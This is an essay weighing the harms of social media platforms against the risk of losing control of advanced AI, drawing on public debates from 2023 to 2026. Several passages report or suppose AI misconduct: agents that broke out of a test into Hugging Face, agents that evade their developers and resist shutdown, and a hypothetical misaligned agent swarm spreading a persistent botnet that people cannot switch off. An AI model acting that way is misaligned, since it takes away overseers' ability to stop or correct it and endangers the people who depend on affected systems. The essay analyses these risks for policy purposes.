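# Weighing the harms of today's platforms against the risk of losing control of advanced AI

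## What is being compared, and how the dispute arose

Large online platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok harm some of their users today, and advanced AI systems may one day escape human control. Governments, charitable foundations and researchers have limited money, staff and time, so they have to decide, openly or by default, how much to give to each problem. They disagree sharply, partly over facts such as how much damage the platforms do and how likely loss of control is. They also disagree about whether anyone can sensibly weigh a present harm against a catastrophe that may never happen.

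### The two harms

A platform harm is damage that a large online platform causes or worsens through its design, ranking systems or advertising business. Bullying and fraud existed before Facebook, so only the harm that platforms add should count in the comparison. Much of this added harm comes through recommender systems, the software that chooses which items each user sees, usually to maximise predicted engagement (clicks, replies, minutes watched).

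Critics of the platforms mostly point to six kinds of harm. Feeds that hold people's attention for hours may worsen depression, anxiety, sleep or eating disorders, especially among teenagers. Swindlers reach victims through fake accounts and paid advertisements, and the platform earns money from the advertisements. Adults who want to abuse children use friend suggestions and private messages to find them. Ranking systems that reward outrage can spread calls for violence against a minority during a conflict. These systems may also make politics more hostile and voters less well informed. The advertising business depends on detailed records of what people read, buy and visit, and companies can leak or misuse those records. The evidence is much better for some of these harms than for others, and a court award against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does not measure how much harm its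 products do.

Definitions of loss of control vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, offers one with unusually broad backing. It defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task, like the one behind ChatGPT) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, the systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control and a tendency to use them in harmful ways, and people would have to deploy them with enough access to do so. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does not meet this definition. An AI agent that breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face hack of 2026, does not meet it either, as long as people can still stop the agent without extreme cost.

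Loss of control would also not necessarily mean extinction. The scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* vary in severity, and only some experts give credence to outcomes as bad as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The risk of such an outcome is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Multiplying the probability of losing control by the badness of extinction treats every milder case as if it were extinction.

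### Why "near-term versus long-term" is a poor label

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) showed that "near-term" and "long-term", the labels people often use for the two sides of this choice, combine four separate questions about what a researcher works on. The first, capabilities, is whether the work concerns current AI or much more advanced systems. The second, impacts, is whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects far in the future. The third, certainty, is whether the effects are well understood or speculative. The fourth, extremity, is whether the researcher cares about effects of every size or mainly about very large ones. The answer to each is a matter of degree.

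An investment scam on Facebook is at the "near" end of all four dimensions, but most cases don't fall at the same end of every dimension. The table shows where two such cases, a platform harm and a loss-of-control scenario, fall on each one.

| Dimension | Engagement ranking that makes politics more hostile | An AI agent that evades its developer and resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current: recommender systems already rank political posts | More advanced than today's, by an unknown margin |
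| Impacts | This year's elections, and perhaps institutions decades from now | Possibly within years, and possibly permanent |
| Certainty | The ranking is a fact; the size of its political effect is in dispute | Speculative, with no full instance to study |
| Extremity | Many countries at once, though probably reversible | Anything from a very costly recovery to extinction |

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" fit this comparison poorly, since the platform harm has long-run consequences and the AI scenario might begin soon. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, add that the labels favor one side, because "long-term" suggests foresight and "near-term" can suggest that people who worry about discrimination are short-sighted.

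The confusion has led people to rebut claims their opponents don't rely on. In an example given by Prunkl and Whittlestone, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni replied by citing surveys of experts to show that such AI was not coming soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. They really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet.

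### From the open letters of 2023 to the autumn of 2026

The dispute predates ChatGPT. By 2020, one camp was already calling worries about advanced AI overblown and a distraction, while some in the other camp thought the risks from advanced AI were far greater than any nearer-term problem. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, had compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

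The dispute reached the general public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. Replies came within days, several from researchers whose work the letter cited. One was Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

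Mitchell had written that paper, "Stochastic Parrots", with Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others. They answered the letter together on 31 March, in a statement from DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute that Gebru founded after Google forced her out. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it left out the exploitation of workers and taking of data to build AI products, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They traced the omission to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. They asked for rules that would force companies to disclose their training data and make them accountable for what their products do.

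A one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI (Goudarzi, 2023). The journal *Nature* responded in June with an editorial urging readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

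The following month, the philosopher Huw Price and his fellow academic Matthew Connelly criticized *Nature* in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Price then set out the principle he thought the editors had overlooked, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, *Nature* was arguing from certainty and Price from extremity, so neither could settle the dispute by repeating their argument. Others refused to choose between the two concerns. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay by Brauner and Chan in *TIME* that August, argued for discussing both AI's current problems and its extreme risks, partly because work on the former could help prevent the latter.

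The argument flared up again on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher in his twenties, announced he was leaving the AI company Anthropic. He accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives, and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a risk that people had considered long-term. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%, and that Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development, with support from Altman and Elon Musk.

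Critics responded just as quickly. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued his account of what people inside the laboratories think, but argued that constant talk of the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse. Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher, asked why everyone had focused on one future event instead of the evidence, and said in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that extinction was not a credible risk. The news site Zeteo published two essays. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in one that the threat was real. In the other, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx advised readers to treat the industry's warnings with caution.

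Critics questioned motives more than they had in 2023, because the warnings now came so visibly from people who build and sell AI. Gebru said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), broadcast on 1 October, that company heads were marketing faulty systems as all-powerful while lobbying to police themselves. She called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules that should restrain it. She made the case again in November in Duran's podcast episode *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), which centred on whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme. In a CNN interview, summarised in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she objected that attention to hypothetical machines and rivalry between states was crowding out concern about discrimination by algorithms and the power of a few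 companies.

A prediction can be true even if the person making it has a suspect motive. Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and Coxon gave up his job.

### What changes when platforms are on the other side

Platforms hardly come up in these exchanges. DAIR's 2023 list concerned the making and selling of AI products. That same year, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed to the water and energy that large models consume. In September 2026, a Salon columnist named climate change as the greater threat and quoted Gebru on autonomous weapons and on bosses who use AI as an excuse for layoffs. A 2023 Gizmodo article did count social media among the places where AI already poses risks to society, though, and Gebru had told the Associated Press, in an interview that Fortune (2022) carried, how badly AI-driven social media platforms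 serve Africa. But most writing on "present harms versus existential risk" compares loss of control with the harms of AI products, such as bias or the use of artists' work without permission, so its conclusions don't automatically apply to the harms of platforms.

One difference is how much evidence is available. The big platforms have had enormous numbers of users for well over a decade, so researchers can study what happened to those users, though they still argue about cause and effect. Many harms of generative AI are too new to study in this way.

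Opinions about AI also matter less here, because people who disagree about how impressive language models are can still agree about Instagram. Much of the DAIR authors' disagreement with the Future of Life Institute, by contrast, is about AI's abilities. They think that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do.

The remedies for the two problems also overlap only partly. A law that makes AI developers disclose their training data and answer for their products binds the companies whose future systems might escape control, so one regulator could plausibly pursue both aims. A duty to check who is buying advertisements, or to switch off autoplay for children, doesn't limit the training of advanced AI, so anyone who claims that work on platforms also protects against loss of control has to show how. Google and Meta both run platforms and develop advanced AI, and a chatbot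 inside Instagram raises both sets of concerns, but OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell AI.

### What there is to decide

The choice comes up in ordinary decisions. A foundation with one grant to give must choose between a team that tracks scam advertisements and one that tests whether AI agents evade oversight. A legislature has time for either a child-safety bill or an AI bill before the session ends. A regulator must assign its few engineers, and a graduate must pick a field. Critics of existential-risk work complain that its supporters recruit students better, place sympathetic people in influential posts and draw funders away from present harms. Bristow and colleagues record this complaint without taking a side. Some supporters deny that the imbalance exists. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to catastrophic AI risk reduces attention or resources for present harms,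 and it needs evidence. Even The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, which harshly criticizes the panic of September 2026, counts it as good news that more lawmakers were talking seriously about regulation.

Comparing such options relies mainly on two ideas from economics, expected value and break-even probability. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a woman is sure to spend £20 this year on replacing worn-out charging cables, and has a 5% chance of smashing a phone that would cost £600 to replace. The expected cost of the smash is 0.05 × £600, or £30. By this measure the phone deserves more of her care than the cables, even though it will most likely survive the year. The two costs would be equal if the chance of a smash were £20 ÷ £600, about 3.3%, which is the break-even probability. For platforms and AI,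 it is the probability of loss of control at which the two expected harms are equal. It is useful because people who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below the break-even point.

Deaths, fraud and teenage misery don't have prices as the phone and the cables do, so economists have to supply a common unit. One is the value of a statistical life, the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Another is the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a scale of 0 to 10, for one person, for one year.

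Expected value measures how big a problem is, but where a funder should spend the next pound depends on marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money or work. For example, suppose a student has one free evening and two exams. The first exam counts for 70% of her grade, and she already expects 95 out of 100. Another evening of study would add one mark, worth 0.7 points overall. The second counts for 30%, but she expects only 50, and an evening would add ten marks, worth 3 points. She should study for the second exam, even though it counts for less. Funders apply the same reasoning when they ask about neglectedness, which is how little money and work a problem receives relative to its size. There are often cheap, useful things left to do about a neglected problem, though some problems get little money because nobody knows how to spend it well.

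People who have thought about the choice tend towards one of three positions. Some would deal with platform harms first, because they are hurting people now and governments already know of measures that could reduce them. Others would deal with loss of control first, because even a modest chance of an irreversible catastrophe outweighs a great deal of ordinary damage, and because any protection has to be in place beforehand. A third group treats the two as one problem, because the same commercial pressures and weak oversight produce both kinds of harm. Some in this group also point to accumulative risk, an existential risk that builds up through many smaller harms that weaken society, without any single decisive event.

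## The case for dealing with platform harms first

People who would deal with platform harms first usually argue that these harms are happening now, that researchers have documented them, and that the people harmed can be identified and are owed a remedy. They say governments already know of measures that would help, and can check whether those measures work and change them if they don't. They also argue that the companies responsible benefit whenever the discussion shifts to machines that don't exist yet.

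This case combines arguments from different people, most of whom are discussing AI in general. Some of these arguments apply better than others to Facebook or TikTok.

### Harms that are already happening

In its 2023 reply to the pause letter, DAIR called the harms of AI "real and present" and traced them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball lists fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, violations of artists' copyright and deepfakes that subvert democracy, and wants urgent legislation on them. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues give a similar list that includes misinformation and threats to privacy. They worry that nobody deals with these harms because they look trivial next to the end of humanity.

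All three describe AI in general, though some of what they describe, especially fraud and misinformation, also spreads through platforms. The point about certainty is stronger for platforms because they have a longer record.

But a harm that everyone can see may still be the smaller one. A town council can count the cars that potholes damage every year. It has no such count for the dam above the town, which has never failed. That difference doesn't justify spending the whole budget on potholes, because the count makes the council more certain about pothole damage without measuring the risk from the dam.

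One reply is that engineers can estimate the chance that a dam will fail because other dams have failed. No AI system has escaped human control in the full sense, so any probability has to come from someone's judgment. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp make this complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. They point out that anyone can observe how often a coin lands heads, while a survey about future AI collects personal opinions. Ball says Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction seems "plucked out of thin air". Sara Hooker reminded NDTV that Sam Altman had thought GPT-2, which now looks quaint, too dangerous to release.

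These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but they apply equally to a figure close to zero, which a government would need in order to set the danger aside. Anyone who wants to put platforms first because their harms are more certain has to argue that loss of control is improbable, and showing that nobody knows the probability is not enough.

Loi and colleagues offer another reply without dismissing long-term risks. They suggest that human rights violations can erode democracy, that eroded democracies fail to coordinate, and that without coordination countries can't deal with threats to their existence. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as one that starts with misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones), and say it gets far less attention. If they are right, the documented harms are more serious than they look. But the argument then no longer rests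 on certainty, because every step after the first is also a forecast. They concede that the suspected bias against such long causal chains still needs empirical research.

### What the victims are owed

*Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, by Belshaw, quotes an interview with Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal. She says that the deployment of AI already threatens or shapes the lives of low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. She argues that waiting for a danger that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that these people's troubles don't matter until then.

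Timnit Gebru shares the concern. Her institute starts its research from the places and people AI is most likely to harm, according to the Fortune interview in which she criticized social media platforms. She also wants people harmed by technology to have a say in what replaces it, according to Time's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022). Jecker and colleagues argue on grounds of justice that people alive now should be able to lead at least minimally good lives, and that efforts to fix AI should begin with the communities it has hurt.

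People harmed by a platform have a strong claim to redress, but the claim is against whoever harmed them. If a family proves in court that Instagram's design injured their daughter, Meta owes them compensation. That doesn't oblige a foundation that had no part in the injury to spend its next grant on Instagram. Governments are in a different position, because they let the platforms grow with few rules and only they can force Meta to pay. But when Meta and the plaintiffs largely pay for a lawsuit, most of a regulator's budget is still free for other things.

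The potential victims of an AI catastrophe also have a claim, to protection rather than compensation. Nobody can name them yet, but aviation regulators owe safe aircraft to the passengers on the next plane to crash, whom nobody can name either. If the catastrophe were extinction, no court would be left to award damages. Whittaker's list would then be of little help in choosing between the two problems, because low-wage workers and disabled people would die along with everyone else.

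Her argument does succeed against a government that neglects present victims while it waits for a danger that threatens the powerful. Jecker and colleagues would also object to the comparison itself. They agree that the trillions of people who may live in the future count, but think ethics involves more than arithmetic. This is an objection to adding up harms across people at all, so it would apply even if everyone agreed on the numbers.

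### Remedies and feedback

The proposed remedies are mostly familiar, such as the transparency and accountability that DAIR asked for in 2023. AlgorithmWatch is developing tools for fundamental rights impact assessments, which are structured reviews of how a system may affect people's rights, carried out with input from a range of people. Neither proposal requires anyone to know how intelligent AI will become.

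For platforms, some of the remedies are simpler still. A regulator can make Facebook check the identity of everyone who buys an investment advertisement, then compare fraud reports before and after. If swindlers switch to hacked accounts, the regulator will see reports climb again and can change the rule. Chatbot safeguards can also be tested and corrected. AlgorithmWatch examined safeguards against election misinformation during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that they did not reliably recognize and protect regional candidates. A developer can fix such a fault, and the researchers can test again at the next election.

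Political hostility is harder to regulate than scams, because it is much less obvious what a regulator should change about a feed to reduce it, or how she would know that the change had worked. A government that insisted on measurable results would probably spend its money on scams and leave politics alone. Loi and colleagues accuse longtermists of giving less weight to dignity and justice because these are hard to put into equations, and such a government would tend to do the same.

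A bigger difficulty is that people can learn only from mistakes they survive. The advertising regulator can correct a bad first attempt, but if a harm is irreversible, it may be too late to improve the safeguards by the time measurements show they are inadequate. This matters most for extinction, and less for milder scenarios in which people regain control after severe losses.

People also get some feedback on advanced AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, people could study how it happened and fix the problem. But people can learn about the next incident from a near miss only if the two are similar, and a more capable system might fail in a way that earlier ones didn't.

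Loi and colleagues say that the task is to leave behind institutions that can handle whatever the future brings, and that holding companies accountable now is how to build them. A government that has never made a technology company open its records will struggle to do so for the first time in an emergency. But not every institution built for platforms would help with advanced AI. Checks on advertisers do nothing to control how advanced AI is trained, while a law that makes companies report serious incidents involving any of their products could help with both problems.

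### What the companies gain

Critics also ask who benefits from talk of extinction. Gebru told Democracy Now! that regulatory capture is partly about self-policing, which would spare company heads from being held "liable through existing laws". In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Gebru's co-author Emily Bender compares the warnings to telling the public to look away from environmental damage and exploited workers.

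The columnist Natasha Lennard makes a more careful version of the argument in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026). She declines to guess what the executives believe, but says that talk of existential risk gives them a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, and that it came just as Americans with different politics were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. Her examples are about AI infrastructure and AI in war, not platforms.

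Loi and colleagues explain why worrying about extinction might suit an AI company. The company's profits are safe if AI stays controllable, and they no longer matter if AI escapes control and kills everyone, so the worry costs the company nothing in the near term. Paying for safety research also makes it look responsible. This explanation leaves out the possibility that a government believes the warnings and limits the training of new models, which would cost the company money at once.

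It is also unclear whether the warnings are good for business. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell during the September panic. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the fear of extinction is baseless and calls the executives' warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The Contrarian argues instead that awe at a dangerous technology attracts funding and that a slowdown could give some companies time to raise profits before they sell shares to the public. Both could be right, since the same warnings may frighten voters and impress investors.

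Even if the companies do gain from fear of advanced AI, the danger could still be real, just as burglary is real even though locksmiths profit from the fear of it. A speaker's motive matters when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on, as when an Anthropic employee gives a probability without saying how he reached it. It matters much less for a published argument or experiment that outsiders can check. Ball thinks that Hubinger and Jacob Coxon were both sincere.

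People on the other side have motives too. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg published a manifesto in August 2026 arguing that the most common fears about AI were overblown. Meta would lose money from strict rules on either AI or platforms. Researchers who study present harms could also win grants if public concern shifted toward those harms. Gebru has described these researchers to The Markup as extremely under-resourced.

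Zuckerberg's manifesto is a problem for the argument from motive when it is applied to platforms. Meta has perhaps the most to gain from distracting people from Instagram, yet Zuckerberg tells them not to worry about AI. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic do warn about AI, but their companies mainly sell AI rather than run social platforms. Musk fits the argument better, since he controls the platform X and joined the call for a slowdown.

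Whatever the motives behind them, critics can still object to the way people describe the dangers of AI. Gebru told The Markup that calling language models intelligent lets companies escape their responsibility to build safe systems. The Contrarian borrows a phrase from the writer Dan Davies and calls superintelligent AI an "accountability sink", something people can blame so that nobody is held responsible. Platform companies can already blame the algorithm when misinformation spreads or users become radicalized.

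The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, says much the same about the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and they could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. She is probably right to blame OpenAI, but the company's carelessness doesn't show that the model was safe, and careless engineers are one way people could lose control of a more capable system. If such accidents are "totally preventable", as LeCun says, that is an argument for making the companies prevent them.

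### LeCun and control over information

LeCun's priority differs from Gebru's. He told a group of British parliamentarians in January 2026 that the biggest risk he saw was the "capture of information by a small number of companies through proprietary systems", according to CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026). He expects people to get nearly everything they read through AI assistants, and wants many different assistants for the same reason a country needs many newspapers. The broadcaster TVW quotes him calling centralized control of AI the biggest danger because of what it would do to "our information diet".

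LeCun is talking about assistants, but recommender systems already work in a similar way, and a handful of companies own the most popular ones. Research on feeds is therefore some evidence about what he fears, though an assistant that answers questions may influence people quite differently from a feed that ranks posts. The danger he describes is also a forecast, so the argument that documented harms should come first doesn't apply to it.

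His remedies would not satisfy the other critics either. He opposes any regulation of research and development, which he thinks would help the largest companies shut out competitors. But he wants rules where the use of AI may seriously affect people's rights. He also promotes federated learning, in which organizations train a model together by exchanging its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) while each keeps its own data.

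Whether that makes the world safer depends on what the danger is. If the danger is in who controls AI, a hundred independent developers are better than three. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that a superintelligent system built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. If he is right, nobody would control such a system, and more developers would mean more chances for one of them to build it.

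LeCun has held this view for years. While still at Meta, he accused Geoffrey Hinton and other AI pioneers of fear-mongering that helped corporate lobbyists, The Decoder reported. He now runs his own company, AMI Labs. Zuckerberg's manifesto also names too much power in the hands of one government or company as the biggest risk of AI, though he runs the company that decides what appears in Facebook and Instagram feeds. Their interests don't make the worry wrong, just as Anthropic's interests don't make Hubinger wrong.

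### A regulator in 2005

Imagine a regulator in 2005 who has one small team to assign. She could put it on spam, which fills inboxes and carries many frauds. Facebook is a year old and open only to students, but a colleague has a hunch that social networks might one day harm teenagers or elections, so she could have the team look into them instead.

When social networks were new, the rule that documented harms come first would have favored dealing with spam instead. Spam was already happening, its victims could show the emails, filters and fines existed, and anyone could count the messages that got through. Worries about social networks were guesses about companies that might not last. Following the rule would have meant ignoring the companies that its supporters now want to deal with first.

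In her defense, someone in 2005 could have had a hunch like the colleague's about dozens of new technologies. Most of them came to little, and social networks stand out only in hindsight. She might also have regulated the wrong thing. Facebook didn't introduce its News Feed until 2006, so a rule written in 2005 could hardly have dealt with ranking by engagement. Governments can still change how platforms work two decades later, though that won't undo the harm done in the meantime.

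On the other hand, her team might have added little to the fight against spam. Email providers were already working on it, because customers leave a service that lets it through. LeCun offers email as a reassuring example, saying in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* that it brought spam and scams and that "we" fixed those too. He overstates the success against scams, many of which moved elsewhere, but filters did improve a great deal. A social network that earns more the longer people stay has no comparable reason to fix a feed that keeps them there too long.

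She could also have taken some modest precautions without knowing what would go wrong, such as requiring social networks to keep records of changes to their products, let independent researchers study the effects, and limit what they collected about children. These rules would have helped against several possible harms, including ones nobody had thought of. They are the sort of institution AlgorithmWatch has in mind, but to get them in 2005 she would have had to move a few people from working on spam to working on a speculative worry.

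If she had put the whole team on spam, the mistake would have been expensive, but she could have corrected it. A government that neglects advanced AI to work only on platform harms is betting that it will also have time to correct its mistake.

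## The case for dealing with loss of control first

People who would deal with loss of control first say the worst outcome would kill everyone, or leave nobody with any say over the future, and that it would be permanent. They think it is likely enough to take seriously. They add that few people are trying to prevent it, and that those few may have only a short time in which their work can help.

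The size of the potential harm isn't enough reason to put loss of control first. A large asteroid could also kill everyone, but a strike this century is very unlikely, and astronomers already track the biggest asteroids. Anyone who wants to put AI first has to show that losing control of it is more likely than such a strike, and that more money or staff would reduce the risk.

### Counting only people alive today

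Supporters often appeal to the interests of people in the far future, but the case can also rest on the interests of people today. Extinction would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive. According to *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, a 1% cut in the chance that everyone dies does as much good as saving roughly 80 million people.

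Multiplying 8 billion by 0.01 gives 80 million, which is right if "1%" means one percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9%. If it means a hundredth of the existing risk, the risk falls only from 10% to 9.9%, and the answer is 8 million.

No single project is likely to cut the risk by a whole percentage point. But suppose a team that tests whether AI agents evade oversight cuts it by a thousandth of a point. In expectation, the team would save 80,000 people for the price of a few salaries, which is remarkable value. Nobody can measure so small a change, though, so the estimate depends on a judgment that the tests help at all. They would increase the expected number of deaths if they helped a company release a dangerous system sooner.

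80,000 Hours thinks a newcomer can make a difference partly because only about 1,000 people work on keeping AI under control. Neel Nanda, whom it advised, was sceptical of longtermism when he was choosing a career, but he decided that advanced AI was a real risk to people today, whatever he thought about the far future. He now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work on the inside.

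### Adding future generations

80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, after which civilization recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if only the living count, but far worse if future generations count too, because none of them will exist. At one generation per century, there would be a million generations in the next 100 million years.

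Future generations could include so many people that, if they count, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs almost any harm to people alive today. Philosophers disagree about whether future people should count, because they disagree about whether it is bad for people never to exist.

The version of the argument that counts only people alive today is also more useful to a government, because evidence could change its conclusion. Platform harms would come first if loss of control proved improbable enough, or if work to prevent it proved ineffective enough. If the argument also counted a million future generations, hardly anything researchers could discover about Instagram would change the conclusion.

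### What nobody can undo

A government that works on advanced AI first can still turn to the platforms later if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. But if it starts with the platforms and people permanently lose control of AI, it can't correct that choice. 80,000 Hours makes a related argument that people have a good chance of eventually solving problems such as poverty and disease as long as civilization continues, while an existential catastrophe would end that progress forever.

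One objection is that many platform harms are also permanent. Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl kills herself after a feed has shown her posts about self-harm for months, and an inquest finds that the feed contributed to her death. Nothing the government does later will help her. If platforms contribute to some deaths every year, a government that postpones work on them for five years can't reverse the deaths that occur in that time.

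Her death can't be undone, but the company can still change what the feed shows to teenagers, or a regulator can force it to, and that may prevent other deaths like hers.

An AI system that nobody can shut down would be different. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries about a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He writes that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If hospital systems failed and patients died, each death would be as final as the girl's. But people couldn't switch off the cause, so more patients could die while engineers tried to regain control.

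Even then, people could disconnect the infected machines, wipe them and rebuild the networks over several years. The takeover would still count as loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because regaining control would be extremely costly, but it would not be irreversible. It would be irreversible only if the system survived every attempt to remove it, perhaps by copying itself faster than people could clean their computers.

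So the argument from irreversibility applies only to the worst scenarios. Anyone who relies on it should use the probability of those scenarios, which is lower than the probability of any loss of control.

Some platform harms are also harder to correct than a feed that shows self-harm posts. If ranking by engagement makes politics more hostile, it affects the voters and legislators who would have to change the rules, and they may find it harder to agree on a remedy the longer they wait. Still, if they passed a law, they could expect Facebook to obey it, but they could not expect the botnet to.

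### A low bar for attention

Price's principle is that the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can ignore it. A loss ten times as great therefore justifies the same precaution at a tenth of the probability. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse.

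His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rubber seals for the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that the seals might fail. On the eve of the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management was aiming for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards estimated it at about 1 in 100.

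Price wants a much stricter standard because AI could endanger eight billion people. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He doesn't say what would correspond to a flight, which could be a new model or a year of using all models. But worried researchers estimate a risk so far above one in 10 million that the choice hardly matters.

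One objection is that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI catastrophe. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that people have to use experts' rough judgments whenever doing nothing is also a choice. Another objection is Pascal's mugging, the worry that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. This depends on trusting the experts, and he acknowledges that major figures in the field disagree. But he thinks the sceptics carry the heavier burden of proof, because the harm would be so great if they were wrong. Someone like Yann LeCun would have to be almost certain he was right before a government could safely ignore the danger.

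This is a good argument for paying attention to loss of control, but it doesn't show that loss of control should come first. A family with a gas boiler should buy a carbon monoxide alarm, because the alarm is cheap and a leak could kill them all. They still have to decide whether to spend the next £2,000 on a safer boiler or on the rotten stairs where the children keep falling. The right choice depends on how dangerous each one is and how much each fix would help.

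Price asks why people can't care about both kinds of AI risk, and recommends a joined-up approach even when money is short. He doesn't claim that AI catastrophe should come first. His argument is effective against *Nature*'s advice to stop talking about doomsday, but a foundation can't use it to decide which of two teams should get its grant.

### The warnings of September 2026

If catastrophe is as likely as some people at the AI companies believe, loss of control easily meets Price's bar. Three of them said so publicly in September 2026, though their claims were rather different.

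Jacob Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In his resignation post, most of which appears in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire power and resources of their own. He wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", which would rank AI above both social media and nuclear weapons, though he gave no probability and made no specific comparisons. He thought American laboratories could agree to slow down, but that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

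Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the probability of "above 10%" that many newspapers repeated. He wrote that he thinks the risk from present models is low. He fears superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems, so his estimate is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

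Dario Amodei's essay with the botnet scenario gives two reasons for slowing down. One is the Hugging Face attack, and the other is that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected in November the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that good choices can make the risk very small. If he is right, Hubinger's 10% is partly a prediction of how people will behave, and work that changes their behavior can lower it.

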